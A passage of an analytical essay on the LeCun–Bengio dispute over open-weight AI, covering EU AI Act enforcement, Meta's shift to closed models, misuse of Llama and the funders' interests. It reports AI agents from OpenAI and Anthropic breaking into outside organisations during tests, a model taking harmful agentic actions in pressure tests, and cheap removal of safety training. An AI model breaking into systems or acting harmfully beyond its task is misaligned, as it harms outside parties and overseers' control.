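The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral and IBM also signed, though both publish open-weight models, so a commitment to openness doesn't by itself explain Meta's refusal. Signing also doesn't show enthusiasm for the law. The Decoder reports that Mistral and several other European companies had recently asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission declined.

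None of the leading Chinese developers of open models is on the list of signatories, so the Code's commitments do not cover the companies that publish the most capable weights. These companies still have the same legal duties as everyone else if they offer their models in the EU.

### What the EU has enforced so far

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market by the start date, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

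The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a test may include access to a model's weights, and the Commission may require the developer to stop logging what the testers do.

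On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

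For an open model, a recall could only stop further distribution of the weights. The implementing regulation gives the Commission a more useful power, to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, even before it opens formal proceedings.

The first hard case, which does not involve open weights, began when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. The AI Office asked both companies for more information about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had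 requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. But people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that such incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased research model, which supports the experts' doubts. However, some ran on a public model, and OpenAI had accepted by signing the Code that it should assess risks during development. The break-in also happened before the Commission could impose fines, which may give OpenAI another defence.

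LeCun and Bengio have this same dispute over research. If the exemption covers the break-in, a developer could have a serious accident with a model before the EU's safety rules apply to it. If it doesn't, the EU will regulate some research inside AI companies, which LeCun opposes.

The EU also has trouble finding out what happens inside AI labs. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog post, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

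### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The amendment postponed the rules on certain high-risk uses until December 2027 and those on high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028. It also banned, from December 2026, apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission began enforcing on schedule in August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

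The law began as a way to regulate uses of AI. After the delay, though, a company that uses AI to sort job applications has another year before most of its duties apply, while a developer of a frontier model already has to assess the risk of losing control of it. For now, the EU is enforcing much of what LeCun disliked in the law and has postponed rules on uses, the kind he prefers.

### Whose premise does the threshold reflect?

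Below the threshold, the EU gives some weight to LeCun's view that open models benefit science and smaller companies. Developers of open models have lighter duties than developers of closed ones, though they still have to respect copyright and describe their training data.

The threshold reflects Bengio's premise that a sufficiently capable model can be dangerous whatever its intended use and whether or not it is open. LeCun could accept a threshold in principle and still argue that the EU set it far too low, since it covers a model from 2024 that caused no catastrophe.

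He would have a fair point, because the threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures training effort, not danger. It will also cover more models as developers use more computing power. If that use grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Andreessen Horowitz cited, a developer whose model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it with a new model in about 20 months. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the open-source exemption will eventually cover only models far behind the frontier.

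Bengio didn't get everything he wanted either. A developer whose model is above the threshold doesn't need a licence, and it can publish the weights if it finds the risk acceptable and can defend that judgement to the AI Office.

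## Does Meta's retreat from open weights count against LeCun?

A company needs a reason to publish a frontier model's weights, even where the law allows it. Meta had one for several years, and LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, argued for openness inside and outside the company. In April 2026, five months after he left, Meta released a new flagship model without its weights. By October it was publishing weights again, but not those of its best model.

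Meta's retreat weakens LeCun's case for open weights if open release depended on one company's commercial plans. It is much weaker evidence against his claim that people can control advanced AI, because he was talking about a design that none of Meta's released models use.

### From a leak to a strategy

Meta was cautious at first. According to Fast Company Middle East, the company had often resisted releasing technology from LeCun's laboratory because it feared legal trouble and a public backlash. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams reminded chief executive Mark Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on its platforms. They feared that people would misuse an open model and that Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that openness could attract regulators.

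In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and barred commercial use, saying it wanted to prevent misuse. About a week later someone posted the weights online, which is why The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* calls the model "half-published, half-leaked". In June, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to complain about the leak, so Newstead's warning was sound.

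Meta's leaders then debated every week whether to open the next model, Llama 2. By LeCun's account, reported in French Tech Journal, he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for release until Zuckerberg agreed. That July, Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*).

Zuckerberg's public defence of openness in 2023 was conditional. He said that Meta's models still had limited abilities and were smaller than Google's or OpenAI's, and that he would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence.

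A year later, Zuckerberg (2024) made a business case for open weights in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which presented Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model at the frontier. He argued that publishing models would not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to them. He also said Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Openness also improved his reputation. Fortune (2024) noted that Silicon Valley developers now saw him as a champion of "democratizing tech", two years after people had mocked his bet on the metaverse.

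### Llama 4 and LeCun's departure

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed many developers. A Meta executive denied accusations that the company had trained the model on test questions. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun later admitted that the published benchmark results were misleading. Zuckerberg responded to the criticism by setting up a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spending heavily on it.

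In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted this with his earlier promises, but his new position was close to the condition he had set in 2023. The timing suggests other motives as well. Llama 4 was nowhere near superintelligence, and Meta had just fallen behind rivals who could learn from anything it published.

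LeCun left Meta in November. He told the VivaTech audience that Meta had pulled his research laboratory into work on the short-term goals of the Llama organisation, and that there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* puts more weight on his worsening relations with Zuckerberg and with Alexandr Wang, the much younger executive who had become his boss. Neither LeCun nor Landymore attributes the departure to closed weights, and Meta released its first closed flagship model after he had left.

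### What Meta released in 2026

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's own products, plus a private preview for selected partners |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed weights |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed weights at launch |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers | Open weights under a standard permissive licence |
| October | Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model | Closed weights |
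| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights under Meta's own, more restrictive licence |

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was at first even less accessible than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) suspected that the company no longer wanted to give up a competitive advantage while it was trying to catch up. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* added that Meta had begun to favour models it could charge for.

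Safety was also a plausible reason to withhold the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological harm before safeguards. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent abuse and monitoring users over long periods. Only the refusals would remain in a downloaded copy, and people can often train those away. Meta assumed that users would not have the weights, so it didn't test what would happen if someone retrained the model to cause harm. The tests it did run therefore could not have justified publishing the weights.

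But safety doesn't explain Meta's decisions in August very well. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights and promised to open them five days later. The model can't have become much safer in five days. In an essay published with the promise, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. He also asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers.

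*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and give the government a reason to support it. Patience sees the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that other companies control. Both explanations are compatible with Zuckerberg's, since a company can believe in openness and also profit from it.

The model Meta finally opened was not its best. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the model is probably a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2. By then Meta had a newer version, 1.3, and had unveiled the much stronger Muse Wonder a few days earlier. The licence requires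 large companies to make a separate agreement with Meta and restricts how people use the model and its outputs, so many developers would not call the model open source.

### Why a company opens its second-best model

Suppose that publishing a model brings Meta $300 million a year in goodwill and free improvements by outside developers (all numbers are invented). If Meta sells no access to its models, it gains the full $300 million. If it could instead earn $2 billion a year by selling access to its best model, and publishing that model would cut those sales by 40 percent, publication would cost it $800 million and leave it $500 million worse off. Publishing an older model might cut those sales by only 5 percent, or $100 million, leaving a gain of $200 million.

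This would explain the pattern of 2026 fairly well even if Zuckerberg's beliefs have not changed. In September he said he was "much more worried about a small number of labs or people having control", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. LeCun has the same worry. But Zuckerberg also made clear that Meta would not open everything.

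Meta's retreat hurt American developers. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Open release continued without Meta mainly because Chinese companies kept publishing weights, for their own reasons.

LeCun has called the victory of open AI "inevitable", comparing it to the software that runs the internet. Meta's behaviour is evidence against the strong form of that prediction, because the largest Western supporter of open models stopped publishing its flagship models for about 18 months and still keeps its best one closed. At VivaTech, the journalist Steven Levy told LeCun that people no longer saw Meta as a leading supporter of openness.

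Meta created PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build neural networks, but handed it to an independent foundation in 2022, and many companies now contribute to it. It would therefore probably survive a change of mind at Meta. Frontier models are harder to protect this way, because someone has to pay for a new and very expensive training run every few months. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who wants support for open AI "beyond these corporate interests". LeCun's Tapestry project is an attempt to provide that support, but it has no frontier model yet.

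### How people have misused Llama

People did misuse Meta's published models. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, which showed how little protection that training gave. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a People's Liberation Army institute, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its terms forbade this, but it couldn't take the model back. In 2025, the security company Recorded Future found that a Russian disinformation network, CopyCop, was running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers to write fake news articles.

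None of this is a catastrophe. CopyCop could have paid people to write its articles, and the Chinese army could have used a Chinese model. The public record is surely incomplete, because nobody can monitor private copies and fraud victims rarely learn which model the criminal used. Smaller harms could be common without anyone linking them to Llama. A catastrophe would be much harder to miss, although investigators might still not discover which model had contributed.

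### Does the absence of a disaster show that the models were weak?

It supports the claim to some extent, and how much depends on the danger one has in mind. Suppose that the Llama models were either too weak to cause a catastrophe or dangerous enough to cause one with probability *q* each year. If *p* is the probability that they were dangerous, judged before anyone released them, then after *n* years without a catastrophe it becomes

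$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{no catastrophe}) = \frac{p\,(1-q)^n}{p\,(1-q)^n + (1-p)}$$

With *p* = 50 percent and *n* = 3, the results are:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe if the models were dangerous | Probability that they were dangerous, after three quiet years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 5% | 46% |

Three years without a disaster are good evidence against the prediction that one would happen almost at once. They hardly count against a risk of 5 percent a year, which would still be an enormous risk to accept. LeCun can fairly say that the early Llama models did not cause the disasters some people feared, but that result doesn't extend to GLM-5.3 or Muse Spark Open, which can do far more. Testing what a model can do gives better evidence than the absence of a disaster, and it can be done before release.

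The controllability thesis gains nothing at all from these years. It says that machines can be safe if they plan with a world model and fixed guardrail objectives. Llama has neither, so three quiet years were just as likely whether the thesis is true or false:

$$P(\text{no catastrophe} \mid \text{thesis true}) = P(\text{no catastrophe} \mid \text{thesis false})$$

Meta's decision to close its weights should not change anyone's opinion of LeCun's position, because it was equally likely whether he was right or wrong. A catastrophe caused with Llama would have been no better as a test. It would have refuted his claim that current models are weak, but it would have fit his existing view that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe. LeCun influenced who could use the models, but he said in the May 2026 podcast that he had had "zero technical influence on Llama", according to French Tech Journal.

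Muse Spark's bad results in some safety tests do not count against LeCun's design either, because he would expect an LLM to behave badly. In one test of how models behave as agents under pressure, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. But such results make it harder for LeCun to defend publishing LLMs.

### What would test the controllability thesis?

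A real test needs a working objective-driven system capable enough to do harm. Suppose AMI Labs built one to order medicines for a hospital. Its engineers would write in advance guardrails such as spending limits and a rule that no ward may run out of a drug. Independent testers would then create situations the engineers had not seen. In one, the system could keep every ward supplied by diverting a delivery meant for another hospital. Pharmacists would judge whether each plan was harmful, because the system's own cost module might miss the harm.

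The testers would also need to run the system with its guardrails switched off. If it never caused harm that way, the task would be too easy to show that the guardrails work. They would then need to put an LLM agent that is equally good at ordering medicines in the same situations. If the agent were as safe as the system with guardrails, the result would give LeCun's architecture no special support.

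The most informative step would be to let the system search through more plans. Byrnes expects a stronger search to find mistakes in the guardrails. If one plan in a million is harmful but looks ideal to the cost module, the chance that a planner comes across at least one such plan among *N* random plans is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

That is 0.1 percent for 1,000 plans, 63 percent for a million and more than 99.99 percent for 10 million. A system could therefore pass every test with a small search and fail almost every time with a large one. It would be strong evidence for LeCun if the rate of harm stayed low as the search grew and the tasks became less familiar, and for Byrnes and Bengio if it rose steeply despite repeated repairs to the guardrails. As with the parking tests of JEPA models, a clean record would be weak evidence without a very large number of trials.

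The system would also have to pass in the faster mode that skips planning. AMI Labs' first demonstrations could test this narrowly in a factory or a clinic.

Open release would need a separate test, in which a second team gets the weights and may change anything, including the cost module. The system could easily pass the first test and fail this one, which would give AMI Labs a good reason not to publish the weights even though hospitals had a good reason to use the system.

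## Do values and interests explain the split better than technical beliefs?

LeCun chairs a company that hopes to replace LLMs, and Bengio runs a non-profit that raises money to make AI safe. Either man might hold his position partly because it serves his interests. They might also agree on most of the facts but disagree about which danger is worse.

### Six premises

The table lists the main beliefs in the dispute, each man's answer, and the policy that each belief supports if it is true.

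| Premise | LeCun | Bengio | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI can be controllable by design | Yes, with fixed objectives and guardrails | Yes, if builders start from a predictor without goals | Continued research on safer designs |
| Current systems are dangerous | They are unsafe by design but too weak for a catastrophe | Yes, and increasingly so | Testing, containment rules and incident reports now |
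| Models give attackers substantial uplift | Little beyond a search engine, and defenders gain too | More with each generation, though in January 2026 he thought open models still did more good than harm | Limits on releasing the most capable models |
| Release is irreversible | Does not dispute it | Yes | Tests before release, not only penalties afterwards |
| Concentrated power is the worse risk | Yes | It is one of three global threats | Open weights or shared public control |
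| Regulators are competent | Yes for products, but he expects companies to capture any regulator of research | Not competent enough yet, but better than leaving companies to decide | Licences |

LeCun and Bengio agree on two of these premises, so those two can't explain the split. Both accept that nobody can recall published weights and, more surprisingly, that people can design advanced AI so that it stays under control. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that after the guardrail, he plans to build an agent on top of his predictor, with the same kind of safety guarantees. He and LeCun do disagree about how to build such a system.

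Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that AI companies' current approach to safety will fail. He won't rely on it because he considers "even a 1% chance" of something going very badly wrong unacceptable.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that cutting the risk from 50 percent to 10 percent would be worth four times as much as cutting it from 10 percent to zero. Bengio answered that on a logarithmic scale the second cut is infinitely better. This is a difference in values, because Wiblin was counting how much each cut would help on average, while Bengio cares more about getting the risk as close to zero as possible. Bengio calls the guardrail's risk threshold a "normative choice" that society has to make.

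### When people agree on the facts

Suppose two people agree that publishing a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that keeping it closed has a 20 percent chance of leaving a few companies in control of what everyone reads (all numbers are invented). Neither choice carries the other's risk. If *K* is how bad the catastrophe would be and *M* is how bad the monopoly would be, publishing is better when

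$$0.01K < 0.20M, \qquad \frac{K}{M} < 20$$

People should publish the model if they think the catastrophe would be five times as bad as the monopoly, but keep it closed if they think it would be 1,000 times as bad. Testing the model could not settle which judgment is right.

The facts still matter a great deal. If publishing had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the limit would rise from 20 to 200,000, and both people would publish.

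LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, so he has no need to say how much of that risk he would accept. His public statements don't show whether he would tolerate more risk than Bengio. The two men might make the same choice if they agreed on the odds.

His other values are clearer. He wants people to have many assistants to choose from and to be able to change them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, gives a related reason for openness: only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property. With a closed service, the company sets the rules and can change them. A person could care about this even if the closed service were cheaper and worked better.

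Bengio shares some of these values, including the wish to spread power, but he wants governments to share control of AI rather than individuals to own it. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like a coalition of perhaps ten governments to make the final decision, so that no single government could seize power.

Wiblin objected that such a coalition could oppress everyone else, or its leaders could turn on their own citizens. Bengio replied that it should start with democracies and a clear treaty, but admitted there was no guarantee it would work. LeCun would probably find this much less reassuring than millions of private copies.

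### People who fit neither camp

Doubting LLMs doesn't necessarily lead someone to oppose rules for frontier models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that LLMs can't reason reliably, yet he supported SB 1047. In an open letter to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill, Marcus pointed out that it required developers to take reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms, not to predict every possible use. He also complained that Li offered no other way to deal with those harms.

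Bengio's argument doesn't require LLMs to be close to human intelligence. He compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which aren't intelligent but must still be tested against safety standards by their makers. LeCun's low opinion of LLMs therefore doesn't by itself lead to his policy position. He must also believe that weak systems can't do serious harm, or that the rules would do more harm than the systems.

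LeCun's policy doesn't depend on his design either, since Li and Andrew Ng support similar policies for other reasons. Li worries about punishing developers for other people's misuse, and Ng compares AI with electric motors. Both arguments would hold even if LeCun's machines with guardrail objectives never worked.

Li and Ng also had interests of their own. Li had founded a startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, and Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies. Marcus nevertheless told Li he was sure she had argued in good faith, and he gave a point-by-point answer that anyone can check against the text of the bill.

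Other people fear a catastrophe and still favour open weights. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote on X in May 2024 that superintelligent AI is very risky and that people should not rush into it. In the same post he supported open models that run on ordinary computers, as a hedge against a few people controlling AI. He thought such models were much less likely to cause a disaster than ambitious companies or armies.

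Buterin and Bengio both fear AI, but they favor different policies because Buterin thinks the danger comes mainly from the largest projects. Someone more afraid of a lone terrorist with a copy of the weights would want them kept private. A person's position on open weights therefore depends not only on whether they fear AI but also on who they think is most likely to misuse it or lose control of it.

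OpenAI is a less clear example. Bengio wrote in October 2026 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the UN Security Council a speech "very similar" to his own. But in July OpenAI had joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of such models, so its signature on the letter may reflect politics as much as belief.

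### LeCun's interests after Meta

LeCun spent twelve years building Meta's AI research, according to VKTR. For part of that time, Meta had a business reason to publish weights because it didn't sell access to its models. A cynic could have said LeCun was defending his employer's strategy.

If LeCun's job at Meta had been the main reason for his position, that position should have weakened after he left in late 2025, especially once Meta began to close its best models. Instead he has argued for openness more fiercely. TechCentral.ie reports that in June 2026 he also called the US order that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models fundamentally wrong. Lifting the order helped Anthropic, a company he dislikes, keep its foreign customers.

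This is good evidence against the idea that LeCun's Meta salary explains his views. He could still be biased, because he has a new company and a reputation to defend after years of public argument.

Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that investors valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion before it was three months old. It had no product or revenue. Investors are betting that LLMs will reach a limit and world models will do better, so LeCun benefits when people think LLMs are weak.

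LeCun applies this kind of reasoning to others. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) quotes him saying that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". By the same test, LeCun has an interest in playing those products down, because he chairs a competing company. He has been more even-handed on the narrower question of AI's effect on jobs, telling people to ignore Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton and himself, and to ask economists who study labour markets.

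### LawZero's interests

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is a non-profit. It presented this form as protection from "market and government pressures" that could compromise safety (LawZero, 2025). Fifteen months later, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the organisation, according to LawZero (2026).

The Canadian government has its own reasons for funding LawZero. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) quotes AI minister Evan Solomon as saying the investment will strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero will also build computing capacity in Canada with two Canadian companies. This national focus may be sensible, but it doesn't fit easily with Bengio's ideal of a global public good. A large grant could also make it awkward for LawZero to criticise the governments that fund it.

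Bengio also benefits if people accept his view of the danger. A law requiring companies to put an independent guardrail on their agents could create the first large market for LawZero's work. His fundraising depends on people believing that AI is dangerous and that he may have a solution.

| | AMI Labs | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Company | Non-profit |
| Money | $1.03 billion from investors | About US$35 million from philanthropy by April 2026, then up to C$300 million from governments |
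| Some of the backers | Nvidia, Samsung, Bezos Expeditions, Eric Schmidt | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Nvidia |
| What would help it | LLMs reach a limit | Governments and companies worry about agents |
| Plans for sharing its work | Sell licences to industry, publish research and contribute open-source software | Publish research and let the board help decide what else to share |

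LeCun's AMI Labs and Bengio's LawZero have some of the same backers. Nvidia invested in AMI Labs and gave LawZero computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested in AMI Labs, and Schmidt Sciences, a charity he co-founded, donated to LawZero. The two organisations' funding sources therefore explain little of the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio.

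Coefficient Giving's support matters more to LeCun. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. Coefficient Giving grew out of that movement. But Bengio changed his mind in early 2023, more than two years before LawZero existed, so donations to LawZero can't have caused the change.

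Neither organisation has promised to publish the weights of its best model. *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup* says the company plans to contribute to research through "open publications and open source", but the company also plans to sell licences. If it builds a valuable model, LeCun will have to decide whether to publish the weights, the same choice Zuckerberg faced at Meta. LeCun's investors may want to keep them private, and publishing them anyway would be stronger evidence of his sincerity than anything he has said.

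LawZero published its formal safety argument in July 2026 and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero's experiments also depend on open weights, because Bengio's team compares its training method with existing open models. But Bengio told Goldman that the board would help with hard decisions about how to share the work, so that nobody could turn it into "a tool of domination". This fits his general support for openness until a model becomes dangerous.

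### The quarrel with Dario Amodei

On 22 November 2026, LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on X of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal", leaving Amodei in control. LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). In follow-up comments, he called effective altruism "a messianic cult" that "basically owns Anthropic".

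LeCun was responding to a video, more than three years old, in which Amodei told senators that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses all control over them. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the video to a hearing on 25 July 2023, where Bengio called for licences.

Some evidence supports LeCun's complaint about GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI, where Amodei was a senior research leader, held back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce convincing fake news. Researchers at Cornell University later had people rate the credibility of its output on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, and a smaller version that OpenAI had already published scored 6.72. By that measure, publishing the full model added almost no risk. But OpenAI published it in November 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to outlaw open models.

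Anthropic also has a clear financial interest. It sells access to closed models, and a company that downloads an open one may stop paying for Claude. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign Nvidia's letter.

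Amodei had not publicly answered LeCun's post by 25 November, but he had already denied the underlying charge. In July, he wrote on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

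Instead he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips for China and on large-scale copying of American models' outputs. He refused to sign the letter partly because of its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the opposite, because a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

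LeCun's claim about Amodei's motive is weak. Seven weeks earlier, LeCun had told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. Amodei could both believe the warnings and profit from them, but then the profit doesn't show that he is lying.

The warnings have also hurt Anthropic. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which about five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics said this talk helped bring about the June order that cut off the company's customers.

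LeCun has a stronger point about the effects of Amodei's proposal. If the tests account for users removing an open model's safeguards, a very capable open model might never pass, even though a closed one with the same abilities could. Mandatory testing could then in effect ban the most capable open models. Amodei would use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and he thinks researchers may find ways to make them safer.

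### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, makes a broader version of this accusation, saying that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. Kahn reports that Amodei replied that his company tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

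The exemptions matter because compliance takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and tests cost $50 million a year (an invented number), they would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue but 10 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million. Exempting the smaller company removes that disadvantage.

But exemptions for startups don't fully answer the charge. The open models that compete most directly with Claude come from developers such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Meta, and these models are too capable to be exempt from the tests Amodei wants. Such rules could therefore protect Anthropic from its strongest open rivals while leaving small companies alone.

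Commercial interest doesn't explain everything the companies do, either. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, yet they signed Nvidia's letter. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. The stricter bill would have applied to Anthropic too, though the company could afford to comply.

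The charge of regulatory capture fits Bengio much less well, because he has no frontier model to protect. In his October letter, he rejected each company's claim that it must win the race because only it would use AI morally, and wrote that none of them is prepared to build AI safely. Licences could still help large companies whatever his motives, so LeCun's warning about the effects of licensing remains relevant.

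### Bengio on fooling himself

Bengio blames motivated reasoning for his earlier neglect of the risks. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix the problem in time. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

He thinks people at AI companies do the same. He told Goldman that people shut out thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said employees of OpenAI and Anthropic may share his fears but believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. In his letter, he asks them to reflect on this choice and says he isn't judging those who stay.

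The diagnosis could also apply to LeCun, who also helped invent deep learning and still works to make machines more capable, but nobody can test that from outside. Someone could explain his position the same way even if he were right.

Bengio turned against the direction of research that had made him famous, which was painful and offered no obvious reward at the time. People seldom adopt a view like that for convenience, so his change of mind suggests that he is sincere, though not necessarily that he is right.

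Motivated reasoning can also lead people to overestimate a risk. In his talk on Scientist AI, Bengio said that love for his children and grandchild made him change course. Love is a good reason to take a risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Someone who can't bear a 1 percent chance of disaster may also find it hard to conclude that the chance is much smaller.

Bengio may now also have a reason to be too optimistic, since his own research is the main reason his hope has risen. He told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI might even be more capable than ordinary models. Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it worked better. Bengio answered that companies don't really understand it and are too busy competing with one another, and he admitted that he had not yet published the mathematics.

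### When motives matter

A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick will earn money if you believe her, but you can ask her to pick it while you watch. If she succeeds, her interest in selling you a new one no longer matters.

Open weights make some claims in this dispute easier to check. Anthropic's researchers had a commercial reason to find fault with GLM-5.3, but other people can download the model and repeat their tests, so nobody has to trust either company. It is harder to check what happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, because OpenAI decided which records the outside investigators could see.

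Outsiders also can't easily check AMI Labs' planned machines or LawZero's predictor, because neither organisation has a finished system. Both founders have staked their reputations and other people's money on their designs. That is a good reason to discount LeCun's confidence in guardrail objectives and Bengio's confidence in Scientist AI, but it doesn't affect whether GLM-5.3 can break into a web browser.
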